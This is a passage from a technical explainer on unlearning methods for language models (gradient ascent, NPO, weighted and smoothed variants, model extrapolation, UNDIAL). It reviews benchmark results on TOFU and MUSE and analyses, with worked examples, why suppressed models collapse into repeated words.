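and point to the factor $1/p$, which grows enormous as $p$ falls. Read alone, this suggests that the updates explode. But under softmax the gradient of $p$ itself shrinks in proportion to $p$, and the two effects cancel, which leaves the constant push above. On either account, a token that the model has already forgotten keeps its full influence on the next update.

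That influence does damage because the same weights serve other text. Once "Bachman" is hopelessly improbable after the question about Stephen King, further updates can't usefully suppress it, but they still alter weights that help the model write about other people or form a sentence at all. (Why the broken text so often consists of one repeated word is a separate matter, and depends on where the lost probability goes.)

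### Gibberish in the TOFU baselines

Maini and colleagues included gradient ascent among the four baseline methods in their TOFU benchmark. Each method made five passes over the forget set at a learning rate of 0.00001. They found that models started to produce gibberish after only two passes, in answers about the forgotten authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

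Their printed example concerns an invented writer, Raven Marais. Asked what comes next in Marais's career, a Llama 2 model replied: "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..." This sample is often used to illustrate gradient ascent, but it came from a version with a KL penalty, so the model broke down even with a term meant to preserve its other knowledge.

Utility stayed nearly level with the smallest forget set, two authors, but this set looked harmless at least partly because Maini and colleagues trained on it so briefly. Two authors have 40 questions, so five passes in batches of 32 amount to about six updates, compared with more than 60 for the set of 20 authors. When Zhang and colleagues later doubled the number of passes, forget quality under gradient ascent on the two-author set peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply.

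The damage also spread unevenly. In a run to unlearn ten invented authors with a retain loss, word overlap with the correct answers fell steeply for the other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for general facts. Maini and colleagues use the term knowledge entanglement for this tendency of unlearning to do more damage to subjects closer to the forget set.

### The retain loss and the KL penalty

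The obvious repair is to train on good text at the same time. Maini and colleagues tried two forms. With a retain loss, the total to minimise is

$$-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$$

where $L$ is the average prediction loss, $S_F$ the forget set and $S_R$ the retain set. With a KL penalty, the second term becomes

$$\text{average over } S_R \text{ of } \;\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid s_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big)$$

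At each position $i$ in a retain text $s$, the KL penalty compares the original and altered models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it can only keep the altered model close to the original. The retain loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, and minimising it can further train the model on the retain answers.

Both terms counteract the damage on retain text and similar text, but neither puts a lower bound on the forget term or specifies what the model should write in response to a forget prompt. To save compute in TOFU, Maini and colleagues drew only one random retain example for each forget example, so a pass over two authors used at most 40 of the 3,960 retain pairs.

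How much fluency these terms restore depends heavily on the test. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, compile results for models that had to forget 400 passages of the first *Harry Potter* book. The retain set was general web text, and the fluency measure was perplexity on Wikipedia articles. For OPT, a model with 2.7 billion weights, perplexity was 15.6 before suppression and about $10^{71}$ after plain gradient ascent. With a retain loss or a KL penalty it was 16.2, so fluency on ordinary prose was almost completely restored. This test does not show whether the model could still write sensibly about Harry Potter.

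On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC news articles with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights, adding a KL penalty to gradient ascent restored most of the knowledge the model should keep but undid most of the suppression. The original model scored 55.2 for knowledge of the articles it should keep. Gradient ascent alone cut this to zero, and the KL penalty brought it back to 44.8. With the penalty, the score for knowledge of the articles it should forget was 50.2, compared with 63.9 for the original model and 33.1 for a model retrained without them.

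On TOFU, Wang and colleagues found a KL penalty insufficient for gradient ascent on all but the smallest forget set. These are model utilities for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, all with the penalty:

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

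The last row is their own method, discussed below. Because utility is a harmonic mean, a single score of zero makes it zero. But utility was also zero with Phi-1.5, and Wang and colleagues' separate measure of retained answers also fell to zero or close to it.

### Why early stopping is hard to set

Since collapse takes a number of updates, a developer might stop before it happens, though the right moment is hard to find. Wang and colleagues find that even plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm when its extent is well controlled.

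Zhang and colleagues tracked the scores through training. When the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors, the forget quality of gradient ascent rose to a peak still below the 0.05 threshold, then fell to almost zero. The best point to stop varied from case to case with no visible pattern. In practice, a developer could not track forget quality to find that point, because measuring it requires a retrained model for comparison, and these methods are meant to avoid retraining.

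Jang and colleagues used a stopping rule that needs no retrained model, but their individual runs show that it can be unreliable. They made the 2.7-billion model forget 128 passages in five separate runs, each with a different random sample. Two of the runs met the thresholds after ten epochs. One of the resulting models still averaged 50.2 on the benchmarks. The other averaged 34.8, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage was 0.4 per cent, against 64.2 for the first model. Its memorisation accuracy had dropped to 16.5, far below the threshold of 34. Each epoch was a single update on the whole forget set, so checking more often would have required smaller updates.

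### NPO: putting a floor under the loss

Zhang and colleagues looked for a loss with the same aim but a lower limit, and found it by deleting part of another method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$. Its loss, in their scaling, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a_w \mid q)}{p_{\text{orig}}(a_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a_l \mid q)}{p_{\text{orig}}(a_l \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

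Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one, and $\beta$ is a positive setting that the developer chooses. A forget set supplies rejected answers but no preferred ones. So Zhang and colleagues drop the first term in the bracket. Write $r$ for the ratio $p_\theta(a \mid q)/p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid q)$, the answer's new probability divided by its original one. With a factor of 2 for convenience, what remains is

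$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log(1 + r^\beta)]$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$, about 13.9 when $\beta = 0.1$. As $r$ approaches zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero, so suppressing an answer can reduce the loss by only a finite amount.

Gradient ascent reappears when $\beta$ becomes very small. In that case $r^\beta$ is close to $1 + \beta \log r$, so $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ is close to $\log 2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log r$, and

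$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} - \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2\right] = \mathbb{E}\,[\log r] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} - \mathbb{E}\,[\log p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid q)]$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights being trained. In the limit the two methods make identical updates.

For any other $\beta$, the difference lies in one factor. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,W\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)\,], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}$$

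which is the gradient ascent update with each example multiplied by $W$. The factor starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less probable:

| Ratio $r$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| $e^{-10}$ (about 1 in 22,000) | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.0001 |
| $e^{-50}$ | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the usual setting for DPO, $W$ falls slowly as $r$ shrinks. If $r = 0.01$, then $r^{0.1}$ is 0.63 and $W = 1.26/1.63 = 0.77$, so an answer that has lost 99 per cent of its probability still receives about three quarters of the original weight. $W$ does not fall to about 0.013 until $r = e^{-50}$, where $r^{0.1} = e^{-5} = 0.0067$.

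The ratio $r$ can get as small as $e^{-50}$ because it refers to the whole answer, whose probability is a product over its tokens. In an answer of 50 tokens, $r$ reaches $e^{-50}$ when each token's probability has fallen to roughly a third of what it was. In an answer of one token, that token's probability would have to fall by a factor of $e^{50}$. With the same $\beta$, NPO therefore weakens its updates early on long answers and behaves almost like gradient ascent on short ones.

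### How fast the two methods diverge

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, as the number of updates $t$ grows, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to $t$, while NPO moves it in proportion to $\log(1 + ct)$ for some constant $c$.

The reason is visible in the formula for $W$. When $r$ is small, $W$ is about $2r^\beta$, so each update lowers $\log r$ by an amount proportional to $r^\beta$. Solving that equation gives

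$$\log r \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + ct)$$

NPO becomes very slow but never stops altogether. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would need about 150 times as many updates to move the answer from $r = e^{-50}$ to $r = e^{-100}$ as it had needed to reach $e^{-50}$. Gradient ascent would need the same number of updates for each stretch.

The proof covers logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of input features and is much simpler than a language model. It assumes that there are no more forget examples than features, and that the inputs are bounded in size and nearly orthogonal, meaning that an update for one example barely affects the others. Distance here means the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, and the theorem does not include retain data.

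These assumptions leave out the main source of trouble, which is that questions about invented authors share most of their words and sentence patterns, so updates for one are bound to affect the rest. The theorem also concerns plain gradient descent, while the TOFU experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and so may undo part of any general slowdown. The theorem explains well why NPO should be steadier than gradient ascent, but experiments are needed to show whether it is steady enough.

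### What NPO achieved on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for ten epochs over each forget set and averaged every result over five runs. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, rejection tuning and DPO, in most cases both with and without retain data. For the main comparison, they took each method's results from the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which gives gradient ascent the benefit of ideal early stopping.

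When the task was to forget two authors, NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality, and some older methods also scored above 0.05. With ten authors, only versions of NPO did. With 20 authors, the hardest standard task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to keep forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. Its scores also levelled off after several epochs instead of falling sharply, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

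Further experiments used larger forget sets than the benchmark's designers had planned. NPO with a retain loss still passed when the forget set was 20 or 30 per cent of the data. At 50 per cent its forget quality dropped to about 0.001, but multiplying the retain loss by 5 made it pass again, with utility above 0.55. With a multiplier of 12 it passed at 90 per cent. For these larger sets, forget quality was measured only on the questions about the standard 20 authors, as a proxy for the whole set.

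So the retain loss contributed a good deal to these results. Although its purpose is to protect utility, forget quality on the 20-author task also rose as its multiplier went from 0 to 2, before falling at higher values. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. The result would resemble a retrained model, which would also give a well-formed but wrong answer. If they are right, fluent text helps a model score well for forgetting on TOFU, where the standard is a retrained model.

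Their samples fit that account. NPO with a retain loss gave wrong answers in normal sentences about the forgotten authors and correct ones elsewhere, whereas versions of gradient ascent repeated words or wrote gibberish. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists of sample replies, not a fluency score. In the later KnowUnDo tests, by contrast, judges rated NPO's text almost as low as that of gradient ascent.

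### A preference method or tamed gradient ascent?

Gradient methods are commonly said to ruin fluency, while preference methods preserve it. Because NPO has "preference" in its name, its good results are often counted in favour of preference methods. It does take the reference model, the setting $\beta$ and the shape of its loss from DPO.

Unlike DPO, whose training signal depends on the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, NPO has only one answer and lowers its probability. Nothing in the loss favours a refusal, an invented pseudonym or any other readable reply over a row of commas. For any one example, NPO's update points in the same direction as that of gradient ascent and differs only in length. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, therefore treat NPO as weighted gradient ascent, and use it to represent gradient ascent when they compare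 the directions in which methods move a model's weights.

The MUSE-News results support them. Without a retain loss, NPO scored zero for the knowledge it should have kept, just like gradient ascent. Adding a retain loss raised that score to 40.5, but the score for knowledge of the forget articles was still 54.6, not far below the original 63.9. On TOFU, NPO's bounded loss clearly helped, as the utilities of 0.53 and 0.51 in the table above show. The bound seems to delay the damage by an amount that depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training. That would also explain why Yüce and colleagues got good text from NPO after careful tuning when others had not.

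"Tamed gradient ascent" is therefore a better description of NPO than "preference method", because the method's benefit comes from a shrinking weight on the gradient rather than from preferences.

### Better brakes: the G-effect and weighted gradient ascent

Wang and colleagues wanted to see where in training the harm occurs. Their tool, the G-effect, is the dot product of two gradients:

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$$

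$R(D)$ is the prediction loss on a text collection $D$, and the other gradient comes from the suppression method. A negative value means the next update will make the model worse on $D$. Ideally, the value is large and negative on the forget set and zero or more on everything else.

Within about 60 updates on the ten-author TOFU task, gradient ascent lowered the G-effect on the forget set to about −350,000, and the G-effect on other text fell on a similar scale. Most of the harm came between updates 20 and 40, and the layers nearest the input were harmed more than the later ones. With NPO, the values were thousands of times smaller, and when $\beta$ was 1 or 2, the harm to other text was smaller than the effect on the forget set.

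They also found faults in how NPO weights examples. It tends to favour examples whose suppression does little harm elsewhere, but these often contribute little to forgetting. Some examples whose suppression does considerable harm still get middling weights. Part of the problem may be that NPO gives one weight to a whole answer, so a name gets the same weight as the common words around it.

Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. With $\alpha = 5$, their setting for the ten-author task, a token at $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.59 and a token at $p = 0.5$ gets only 0.03. Training therefore does little to a token once the model is no longer sure of it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a kind of early stopping, though each token has its own stopping point, so the developer doesn't have to guess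 one for all of them.

With a KL penalty, weighted gradient ascent kept utility at its original level in all three TOFU tasks, and it reduced the model's retention of the forgotten answers more than NPO did. It did not closely imitate a retrained model. When Llama 2 had to forget ten authors, forget quality was far below 0.05 for every method, and NPO scored better than weighted gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues still consider their methods more practical than NPO because they better preserve what the model should keep. The result also matters for fluency because it shows that a method whose forget term uses only gradient ascent, with no preferred answer or reference model, can avoid the loss of utility if the ascent stops in time.

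### Smoothed Gradient Ascent

Pang and colleagues instead mix harmless text into the forget term. For each forget text they collect $K - 1$ "normal" texts, which are either similar to it but safe to keep or simple admissions of ignorance. They weight the forget text by $-(1 - \tfrac{K-1}{K}s)$ and each normal text by $-\tfrac{s}{K}$, where $s$ is a smoothing rate. The model unlearns texts with negative weights and learns those with positive weights. At $s = 0$ the method is plain gradient ascent.

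With $K = 4$ and $s = -0.4$, the forget text has a weight of −1.3 and the three normal texts have weights of 0.1 each. The weights always add up to −1, so any learning from normal text requires pushing harder against the forget text. The loss still has no lower bound.

That may be why the repair is partial. In the *Harry Potter* test, Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 9.0 originally, 47.3 after gradient ascent and 11.5 after the smoothed version at its best setting. Other settings gave 18.7 to 28.9. With OPT, the best result was about 670,000, which is far lower than $10^{71}$ but still means the model was ruined. A retain loss or KL penalty did better on both models. One smoothed OPT model had a perfect score for forgetting despite a perplexity of $6 \times 10^{72}$.

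The other two tests add little. On MUSE-News, smoothing raised the score for retained knowledge from 0 to only 1.9, while the original model scored 55.2. On TOFU, Pang and colleagues tried only the two-author task, where gradient ascent had not collapsed (utility was 0.60, against 0.62 originally), so the test could not show whether smoothing prevents collapse.

### Model extrapolation: memorise, then step back

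Huang and colleagues give up gradient ascent entirely. They first fine-tune the original model to memorise the forget set even better, by ordinary gradient descent, with a KL penalty on the retain set. Call the original weights $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ and the result $\theta_{\text{mem}}$. They then move the same way in reverse:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{orig}} - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

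If memorising raised a particular weight by 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 4, the new model has that weight 0.004 below its original value. The idea relies on the model behaving almost linearly near its starting point, so that moving the weights in the opposite direction from memorising causes forgetting.

On MUSE-News, with $\alpha = 4$ and averaging over successive versions of the model, the new method reduced knowledge of the forget articles from 63.9 to 0.8, while the score for the articles to keep was 54.8, nearly the original 55.2. Gradient ascent and NPO scored zero on both. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because gradient ascent and NPO ran without any retain data, but the versions with retain data either lost far more of the retained knowledge or forgot much less.

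Huang and colleagues prove that their training converges without collapse under certain conditions, but the proof covers only the memorising stage, where the loss has a lower bound, and not the step backwards. That step can still go too far, and at $\alpha = 8$ retained knowledge fell to 49.5. The final direction is also close to the one NPO takes, so the method is not a different route to forgetting. It measures the direction while the model still works well and then takes one step of a chosen length, so a developer can try several lengths in seconds without retraining. However, the benchmark scores measure only knowledge, and a model that has lost almost all knowledge of the forget articles could be answering questions about them in clear sentences or in nonsense.

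## Why pushing a word down can make a model repeat itself

When gradient ascent makes a word less likely, other words must become more likely. Which words gain depends on how likely they already were. Working out a single training step by hand is enough to show how a model can come to favour one word.

### One step of gradient ascent

At each position in a text, the model gives every word (here meaning token) $v$ a logit $z_v$ and a probability $p_v$. Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a target word $t$. The derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $1 - p_t$, as in the last section. The derivative with respect to the logit of any other word $v$ is $-p_v$.

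A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_t$ therefore changes the logits as follows:

$$z_t \to z_t - \eta(1 - p_t), \qquad z_v \to z_v + \eta\,p_v$$

The target's logit falls by the step size times $1 - p_t$. Every other word's logit rises by the step size times that word's own probability, so the most likely of these words rise the most.

To find the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e$ to the power of its logit change, then divide by the total. Here are two cases with a vocabulary of four words and a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training but makes the effect visible:

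| | Target | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely target, before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Change in logit | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| After | 0.596 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| Unlikely target, before | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Change in logit | −0.99 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| After | 0.002 | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 |

When the target is likely, its probability falls by about 0.10 and all three other words gain. When the target is unlikely, its probability is already close to zero and can barely fall, yet word A still gains 0.083. About nine tenths of that gain comes from B and C, which the training was not meant to suppress.

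When the target is unlikely, B and C lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more. A word gains probability only if the change in its logit, $\Delta z_v$, exceeds $\log Z$, where $Z = \sum_v p_v e^{\Delta z_v}$ is the total in the calculation. With the likely target, $\log Z$ is −0.14, and all three changes exceed it. With the unlikely target, $\log Z$ is 0.47, and only A's change exceeds it. The most likely word other than the target always gains, because $Z$ is a weighted average of the multipliers $e^{\Delta z_v}$ and that word has the largest multiplier.

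With repeated steps, the first case comes to resemble the second. After four steps, the initially likely target has a probability of 0.08, A is at 0.79, and B and C have started to fall. Starting from the second case, five steps raise A to 0.97. Gradient ascent has no lower bound that would stop this, and NPO's shrinking weight makes the steps smaller but doesn't change which words gain probability.

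### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes this flow of probability at length. Ren (not the Ren of the *SoK* survey) and Danica Sutherland had earlier named it the squeezing effect. In the simple case, the target always loses probability and its strongest rival always gains it. Other likely words tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and the squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the target is already improbable. Trained language models often have peaked distributions, and suppression makes its targets improbable, so both conditions tend to arise during long training.

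Ren also gives an intuitive reason for this. Training can reduce a word's probability by lowering its logit or by enlarging the sum of exponentials in the softmax formula. An exponential grows faster the larger it already is, so raising the top logit is the most efficient way to enlarge the sum. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the argument to whole sequences of words, where penalising an unlikely sequence concentrates probability on the most likely one.

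Ren's experiments on language models used DPO rather than unlearning, but DPO also lowers the probability of a rejected answer. The models were Pythia, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, and Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Ren trained them on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and tracked the probability they assigned to various answers to 500 of the prompts.

In long DPO runs, the preferred answers became less likely along with the rejected ones (this is likelihood displacement, covered in the section on DPO). Strings of random words, which resembled nothing in the training data, also lost probability, much faster than under ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren recorded the word the model ranked first at each position of every preferred answer, given the correct words before it. The sequence of these top-ranked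 words became steadily more likely throughout DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same changes on the smallest Pythia model. The log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 11.9, making it about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the rejected answer fell by 26.4, while that of the top-ranked words rose by 5.9. With a Llama model of 7 billion weights on the same data, the preferred answer's log-probability fell by only 0.06. Size doesn't seem to explain the smaller fall, since a Qwen1.5 model of 7 billion weights showed a fall of 6.2.

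This is good evidence that squeezing happens in real models, though not in all of them. The evidence that it causes repetitive text is weaker, because the sequence of top-ranked words is not text the model wrote and need not be grammatical. However, Ren shows two replies that degenerated into loops, one of which keeps thanking the user, and argues that a model that is too confident in a few words gets stuck repeating them more easily.

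### What the four-word case leaves out

Real training changes weights, not logits, and the same weights serve every context. Ren's derivation simplifies this by training only the last layer, which multiplies a list of numbers $h$, the model's internal summary of the text so far, by a matrix of weights to produce the logits. In that simplified model, a step of gradient ascent in a context with summary $h$ changes the logits in another context, with summary $h'$, by

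$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(h \cdot h')\,(p - e_t)$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities in the first context and $e_t$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other word. The more alike the two summaries, the larger the change. If they are similar, the same words rise and fall in both contexts. A word that was a reasonable alternative in the first gets a boost in the second even if it makes no sense there.

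A forget set contains thousands of positions, many in similar sentences, so these side effects can add up. Ren tested this with a tiny model that has a 16-word vocabulary and predicts each word from the one before. Training it only to make random sequences more likely flattened its distributions. Training it to make some random sequences more likely and others less likely, equally strongly, made the distributions more peaked.

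Pushing one word up and another down with equal force in the same context changes only those two words' logits, because the terms in $p$ cancel. In DPO, this cancellation happens at the first word of the two answers but stops once the answers diverge, because the later words have different contexts. It never happens on forget prompts with gradient ascent or NPO, which have no preferred answer.

The four-word case also can't show which word will become the most likely. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the original model answered that fans could contact Isabella Marquez "via email at" a certain address. Gradient ascent on answers like this makes "at" less likely in that position, yet the damaged model wrote "at" 128 times. Steps at other positions may have made it more likely, but squeezing at a single position doesn't explain why the model repeated that word.

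### From a peaked distribution to a loop

Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. This normally prevents most repetition, because after "at" an address or a place is likely and a second "at" is not. A loop can start when one word is the most likely choice in almost every context, including directly after itself. The model writes "at", and the most likely next word is "at" again.

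If the program draws words at random and "at" follows itself with probability $q$, the average run of "at" is $1/(1-q)$ words long, which is 10 words for $q = 0.9$ and 100 for $q = 0.99$. After the first "at", the chance that the run reaches 128 words is about one in 650,000 for $q = 0.9$ and about 28 per cent for $q = 0.99$.

Loops form much more easily under greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely word. A word with a probability of only 0.3 will keep repeating as long as every other word is less likely, because no random draw can break the run. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used greedy decoding on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights after gradient ascent. When asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, the model wrote "always" over and over. "Always" was therefore the most likely word at each of those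 steps, but the output doesn't show by how much.

Xu and colleagues drew words at random, but with settings that made the procedure close to greedy decoding. They set the temperature to 0.7, which exaggerates differences between probabilities. They also kept only the five most likely words and, among these, only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the temperature is applied first, as is usual, any word with an original probability above about 0.82 becomes the only candidate. Their 128 repetitions of "at" are still stronger evidence of a peaked distribution than the same loop under greedy decoding would be, because with a less peaked distribution another word would almost certainly have been drawn.

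Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 that undamaged models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Ren treats the repetitive replies after DPO as a more severe form of the same fault.

### A rival account: probability scatters

Xu and colleagues explain the damage differently. They compared the five most likely words in a model's output before and after suppression, and described a "probability seesaw" that does not work the same way in Llama 2 and Gemma 2.

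The original Llama 2 model had several strong candidates, and suppression affected them in two stages. First, the top candidate became less likely and the second took its place. The NPO model was at this stage when it gave an email address for Marquez that differed from the right one by a single letter. As training continued, the replacements also became less likely, and the probability spread over random words, as it did after gradient ascent.

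Before suppression, the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights strongly favoured one next word. Suppression spread the probability more evenly over random words, with no clear second choice. After NPO the model repeatedly wrote the French word "profonde", and after gradient ascent it mixed an antique spelling of "myself" with "avoient", an old French verb form. The original model is unlikely to have ranked such words highly when answering an English question about an email address. They are therefore better evidence for scatter, where probability spreads over random words, than for squeezing, where it moves to words the model already ranked highly.

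Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, also attribute the problem to scatter, although they start from the same derivative as the worked cases above. They argue that gradient ascent raises the logits of all other words in a large vocabulary, most of which are irrelevant, and call this gradient spread.

This is only partly right, because each logit rises in proportion to the word's probability. If 50,000 irrelevant words share 1 per cent of the probability, they also share only about 1 per cent of the total rise when the target is improbable. The complaint is stronger when no rival stands out. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.99 and 100 other words have 0.0001 each. As the target is pushed down, their logits all rise equally, and each word ends up near 0.01. The same formula can therefore produce squeezing in a model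 with a strong runner-up and scatter in a model without one, much as Xu and colleagues observed in the first stage on Llama 2 and on Gemma.

Cha and colleagues propose a different loss, the inverted hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_t - \max_{v \neq t} p_v$$

This loss lowers the target's probability and deliberately raises that of its strongest rival, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentrating probability on the top word is what ruins a model. In the worked case with the unlikely target, one step on this loss raises the probability of word A from 0.60 to 0.689, slightly more than a step of gradient ascent does. The loss reaches its minimum when a single rival has all the probability.

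Yet Cha and colleagues report that their method did little harm to GPT-Neo, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 models. They combined the new loss with a way of choosing which parts of the weights to train, so the loss may not be the only reason. But the loss itself could be gentler, because in the same worked case it lowers the target's logit by only 0.016, while gradient ascent lowers it by 0.99. Its pushes on all the words also fade as the rival's probability approaches one. Gradient ascent's pushes never fade in this way, so it keeps disturbing other contexts through the shared weights. Continued pushing may therefore do more harm than concentrating probability on the rival in one context.

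### Squeezing first, breakdown later

Li and colleagues tested directly for squeezing in unlearning, using the TOFU task of making a model forget 20 authors. They sampled varied answers from the original model, grouped them by high, middling and low probability, and tracked each group through training. The most likely answers at first gained probability under both gradient ascent and NPO. They kept that gain under NPO but later lost it under gradient ascent as the model broke down.

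The answers that gained probability were mostly close in meaning to the suppressed ones. When asked which language an invented author writes in, the NPO model no longer gave the exact answer from the forget set but replied, "She mainly writes in English", which is correct. At this stage, squeezing produces fluent text that still reveals the suppressed information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* draws the same conclusion about all methods that lower word probabilities, because softmax can only move probability elsewhere, and some of it will land on answers with the same meaning.

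Following Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues attribute the later gibberish to the weight that gradient ascent gives to text the model has already forgotten, not to squeezing. Their curves don't show where the probability goes after the breakdown, because they track only answers sampled from the original model.

In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of suppressing memorised passages in GPT-Neo, using the version with 125 million weights, and then had the model continue Wikipedia articles. One baseline mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all words, which is the purest form of scatter. The last column gives the MAUVE score, which measures how closely the text resembles human writing, with 1 as the best value.

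| Model | Perplexity | Repetition | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 0.035 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent, weak | 15.1 | 0.053 | 0.573 |
| Gradient ascent, medium | 10.5 | 0.163 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 3.4 | 0.990 | 0.004 |
| Uniform mixing, weak | 76.4 | 0.002 | 0.522 |
| Uniform mixing, medium | 181.7 | 0.000 | 0.224 |
| Uniform mixing, strong | 308.9 | 0.000 | 0.082 |

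Scatter also ruins the text, but makes it unpredictable, with almost no repetition. At full strength, gradient ascent instead produces text that is nearly all repetition. On ordinary prompts in this small model, its late stage therefore looks like concentration on a few words.

The perplexities that Xu and colleagues report are less helpful. Several values for Llama 2 on KnowUnDo are close to 1, which fits a model that concentrates probability on a few tokens. Many values for Gemma are above a million, and some are above a trillion. Spreading probability across many tokens can't explain values this large, because a perfectly even distribution over Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 256,000. The way the researchers calculated perplexity may be the cause.

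Xu and colleagues also translated the output of each layer into words as if it were the last layer. For a question about the mailing address of an invented person, Carlos Rivera, the layers of the original Llama 2 model produced related words such as "address" and "location", along with a fragment of the answer. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before the 20th layer, but only "at" appeared after that layer. The original model's predictions shifted gradually across the layers towards its final prediction, while those of the gradient ascent and NPO models changed abruptly.

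So the damaged model still represented the question's topic, and something in the later layers overrode it. This fits a general boost to one word, as in the last-layer derivation, better than scatter. But this is a single example, and the late layers may only be where the damage becomes visible. Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent did more harm in the layers nearest the input.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of training. Early on, probability moves to strong runner-ups where there are any. Later the runner-ups fall too, and the first word of an answer may come from a nearly random spread. But such a spread can't by itself produce the loops that Xu and colleagues found. They drew each word from at most five candidates, so a flat distribution would have produced a jumble of five words, not one word 128 times. Once a loop is running, the distribution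 must strongly favour one word, however the first word was chosen. A plausible cause is that language models tend to copy words from earlier in the text, and this tendency may be the strongest influence left once suppression has weakened the others. None of these experiments tests that directly.

### Giving training a fixed target

Dong and colleagues argue that gradient ascent and NPO are unstable because they give the model nothing to converge to. Their own method, UNDIAL, first computes the distribution that the model should end up with. It takes the original model's logits, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the word to suppress, and applies softmax:

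$$p_{\text{target}} = \text{softmax}(z_{\text{orig}} - \gamma\,e_t)$$

Ordinary training then moves the model's probabilities towards this distribution. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions, adjusted in this case. The push on each logit is proportional to the difference between the current and target probabilities, so it disappears when the two are equal.

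With $\gamma = 3$, the target distribution for the first worked case is 0.104, 0.597, 0.239 and 0.060. Word A is still 2.5 times as likely as word B. For the case with the unlikely target, the distribution is 0.0005, 0.606, 0.303 and 0.091, so B and C gain slightly instead of losing probability to A.

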